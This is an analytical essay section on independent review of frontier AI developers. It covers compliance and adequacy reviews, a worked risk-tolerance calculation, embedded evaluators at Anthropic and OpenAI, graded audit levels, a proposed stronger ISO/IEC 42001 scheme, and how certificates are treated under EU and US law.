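The developer pays most of the cost of an external review, in fees and staff time, and takes on some security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer who hopes to be rehired may be too lenient, as a certifier may be. Staff may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, although some tell a reviewer things they haven't told their managers.

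Some commitments are also too vague for a reviewer to find a breach. In 2025, Anthropic's framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on its assessments. The company would comply with that sentence whether or not it asked anyone. A useful review should list such sentences so that the developer can replace them with firm conditions.

### Reviews of whether thresholds and safeguards are adequate

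Company B would pass a compliance review because it follows its own rule, which tolerates a gain of 40 percentage points in its biological test. An adequacy review assesses whether the rule is good enough, so it needs reviewers who understand the danger.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes what such reviewers could expect to find at a well-run developer. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity over a period of time. The US aviation regulator, for comparison, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer then chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable sign that the safeguards work, and sets a threshold for each. If the model crosses the danger threshold, the safeguards must meet theirs. If they can't, development pauses until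 they do.

An invented calculation for Company B shows how these numbers depend on each other. Suppose B will tolerate a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a mass-casualty attack. Experts estimate that a model with B's test result would create a 0.5% chance without safeguards. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts that the safeguards stop, they have to stop 80%:

0.5% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.1%

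If B's next model would create a 2% chance of catastrophe without safeguards, the safeguards have to stop 95% of attempts. A reviewer can challenge each number separately, which is much easier than arguing whether 40 points feels too high. B could also discover that its safeguards stop only 70% of attempts and that it should already have paused.

The experts' estimate is the weak point. Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real-world harm in this way is still difficult, and two competent biologists might give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Still, if a developer writes down its estimate, others can correct it. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a numerical tolerance or paired thresholds.

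Campos and colleagues also want a senior manager to own each risk. A chief risk officer should challenge the owners' decisions without making them, a board committee should oversee those decisions, and internal auditors should report to the board. These roles affect who can stop the work, because a manager responsible for both the launch date and the risk has a reason to find the risk acceptable.

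Partial examples of expert review already exist. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage by AI models, METR also interviewed key employees. A customer can read these reviews for free and see where the conclusions depend on evidence that isn't public.

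Such a review covers one report or one danger, so a positive opinion on automated research is not evidence about pathogens. It may also assess a written argument without checking whether staff follow the procedures it describes. A customer with a lot at stake therefore needs a compliance review too. It also matters who chose the methods, because outsiders who only help the developer run its test may repeat its mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments in which outsiders add capacity to the developer's own testing from those in which they use their own methods.

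Most customers can't commission an adequacy review, but they can ask whether one exists and who wrote it. A government or a very large company could require one in its contract.

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

Many reviews come too late to affect the decisions they examine. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months and can follow a model through training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation and benefits if developers want more of it, but the incident supports its argument.

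Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

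On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays further terms from TechCrunch. The two best-documented arrangements differ a good deal:

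| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Agreed claims, specific models and set periods |
| Staff they can talk to | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the restricted categories | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
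| What the developer may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

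In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the pilot falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The terms in the table support that criticism. But OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it was unfavorable, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore be able to find out what Apollo couldn't examine.

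Anthropic's other arrangements give outsiders less freedom. Evaluators in its lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. So the review most relevant to a biological threshold comes with some of the weakest publication rights, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding them.

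Embedded evaluators may also lack independence from the developer. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for that work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's conflict of interest goes beyond the usual one in certification, where the developer pays the certifier, because Accenture also sells services with Anthropic.

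Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison is fair about access but overstates METR's power. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can give orders, while METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If METR objects to a launch, it can publish a warning, but Anthropic still decides whether to go ahead.

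The reports will be free to customers and probably more revealing than anything else on this list, at least about the subjects they cover. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's four assessors as working on alignment, training and monitoring, so someone worried about pathogens will need other evidence. The arrangements are also new, and evaluators could become too sympathetic to the staff after sharing an office with them for years.

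### Graded assurance

These kinds of evidence are hard to compare because "independently reviewed" could describe a week of reading or a year of deep access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reviews. Lead author Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system, while at the higher levels they assume less and examine the whole organization. The first level is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements, and is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels aren't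 yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also cover internal use of AI systems. Its conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped holding, which would improve on a three-year certificate. For example, an opinion that depended on a particular safeguard would expire when the developer replaced that safeguard.

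The proposal has weaknesses. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, and a numbered level could become another badge that companies advertise without its caveats. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no obvious place on the scale, because the auditors examine the organization but may see little of the evidence about its most dangerous models. A customer can still apply the proposal's main idea by asking how much of any review's conclusion depends on the developer's word.

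### Strengthening the certificate itself

Customers and governments could ask for a better certificate instead of collecting other evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 allows certification schemes that incorporate ISO/IEC 42001 and add their own criteria and competence rules. ISO's common rules ban performance limits, but the ban applies to the committees that write ISO's management-system standards. On a plain reading, it wouldn't stop the owner of a separate scheme from requiring one.

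For catastrophic risk, a scheme would need at least three criteria:

1. The certified scope includes training, dangerous-capability testing, internal use and every copy of the model weights.
2. For each named danger, the developer states how much risk it will tolerate and pairs its capability thresholds with safeguards. Independent specialists have to confirm in writing that the pairs are adequate, and the developer pauses if its safeguards fall short.
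3. Before anyone uses a model that is more capable than those already assessed, including the developer's own staff, the certifier checks the test results and the approval. The audit team includes a specialist in each danger who can read the full results.

The second criterion would change the outcome for Company B. If the specialists thought 40 points was too high, the auditor would then have a requirement to cite, and B would have to lower its threshold or give up the certificate. The third criterion would address the problem that releases are much more frequent than the yearly audits.

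The best argument for such a scheme is that many of the procedures it needs already exist, including those for accreditation, complaints and suspensions. Customers also know how to ask for a certificate, whereas few purchasing departments would know how to commission an adequacy review. And a developer that refused to include its research division in the scope would have to do so openly.

Critics could answer that no one can provide all the assurance the scheme is meant to give. Specialists don't agree on safe thresholds, and there may be too few of them to check every new frontier model before its first use. Someone would also have to set the criteria and keep them current. An industry body might make them easy enough for all its members to pass, while a government might take years to update them. Unless the scheme also changed who pays the certifier, it would still depend on its client's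 fees. Brundage and colleagues worry that even specialized frontier audits could devolve into "a checkbox exercise", and buyers might stop asking questions sooner if the certificate were stronger.

These objections apply mainly to the second and third criteria. The first needs no agreement about biology and would require little more than a longer audit, so it seems the sensible place to start. The scheme could also require full access to test results from the beginning and add expert opinions on thresholds after a few trials. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards, which could help keep the criteria strict. Until such a scheme exists, customers can write the first criterion into their contracts.

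### The certificate's legal weight

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a system that meets a harmonized European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not such a standard. The label "EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026" on the European edition doesn't change this, because adoption as a European standard is a separate step from publication in the Journal.

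California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards. A developer can cite its certificate in that explanation, but the law doesn't treat the certificate as proof of adequate catastrophic risk governance.

Colorado's 2024 AI law offered legal protection to companies that followed recognized risk management frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001. The law was about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the protection would have had little to do with catastrophic risk. Colorado postponed the law before it took effect, and anyone relying on a certificate there would need to check the current text.
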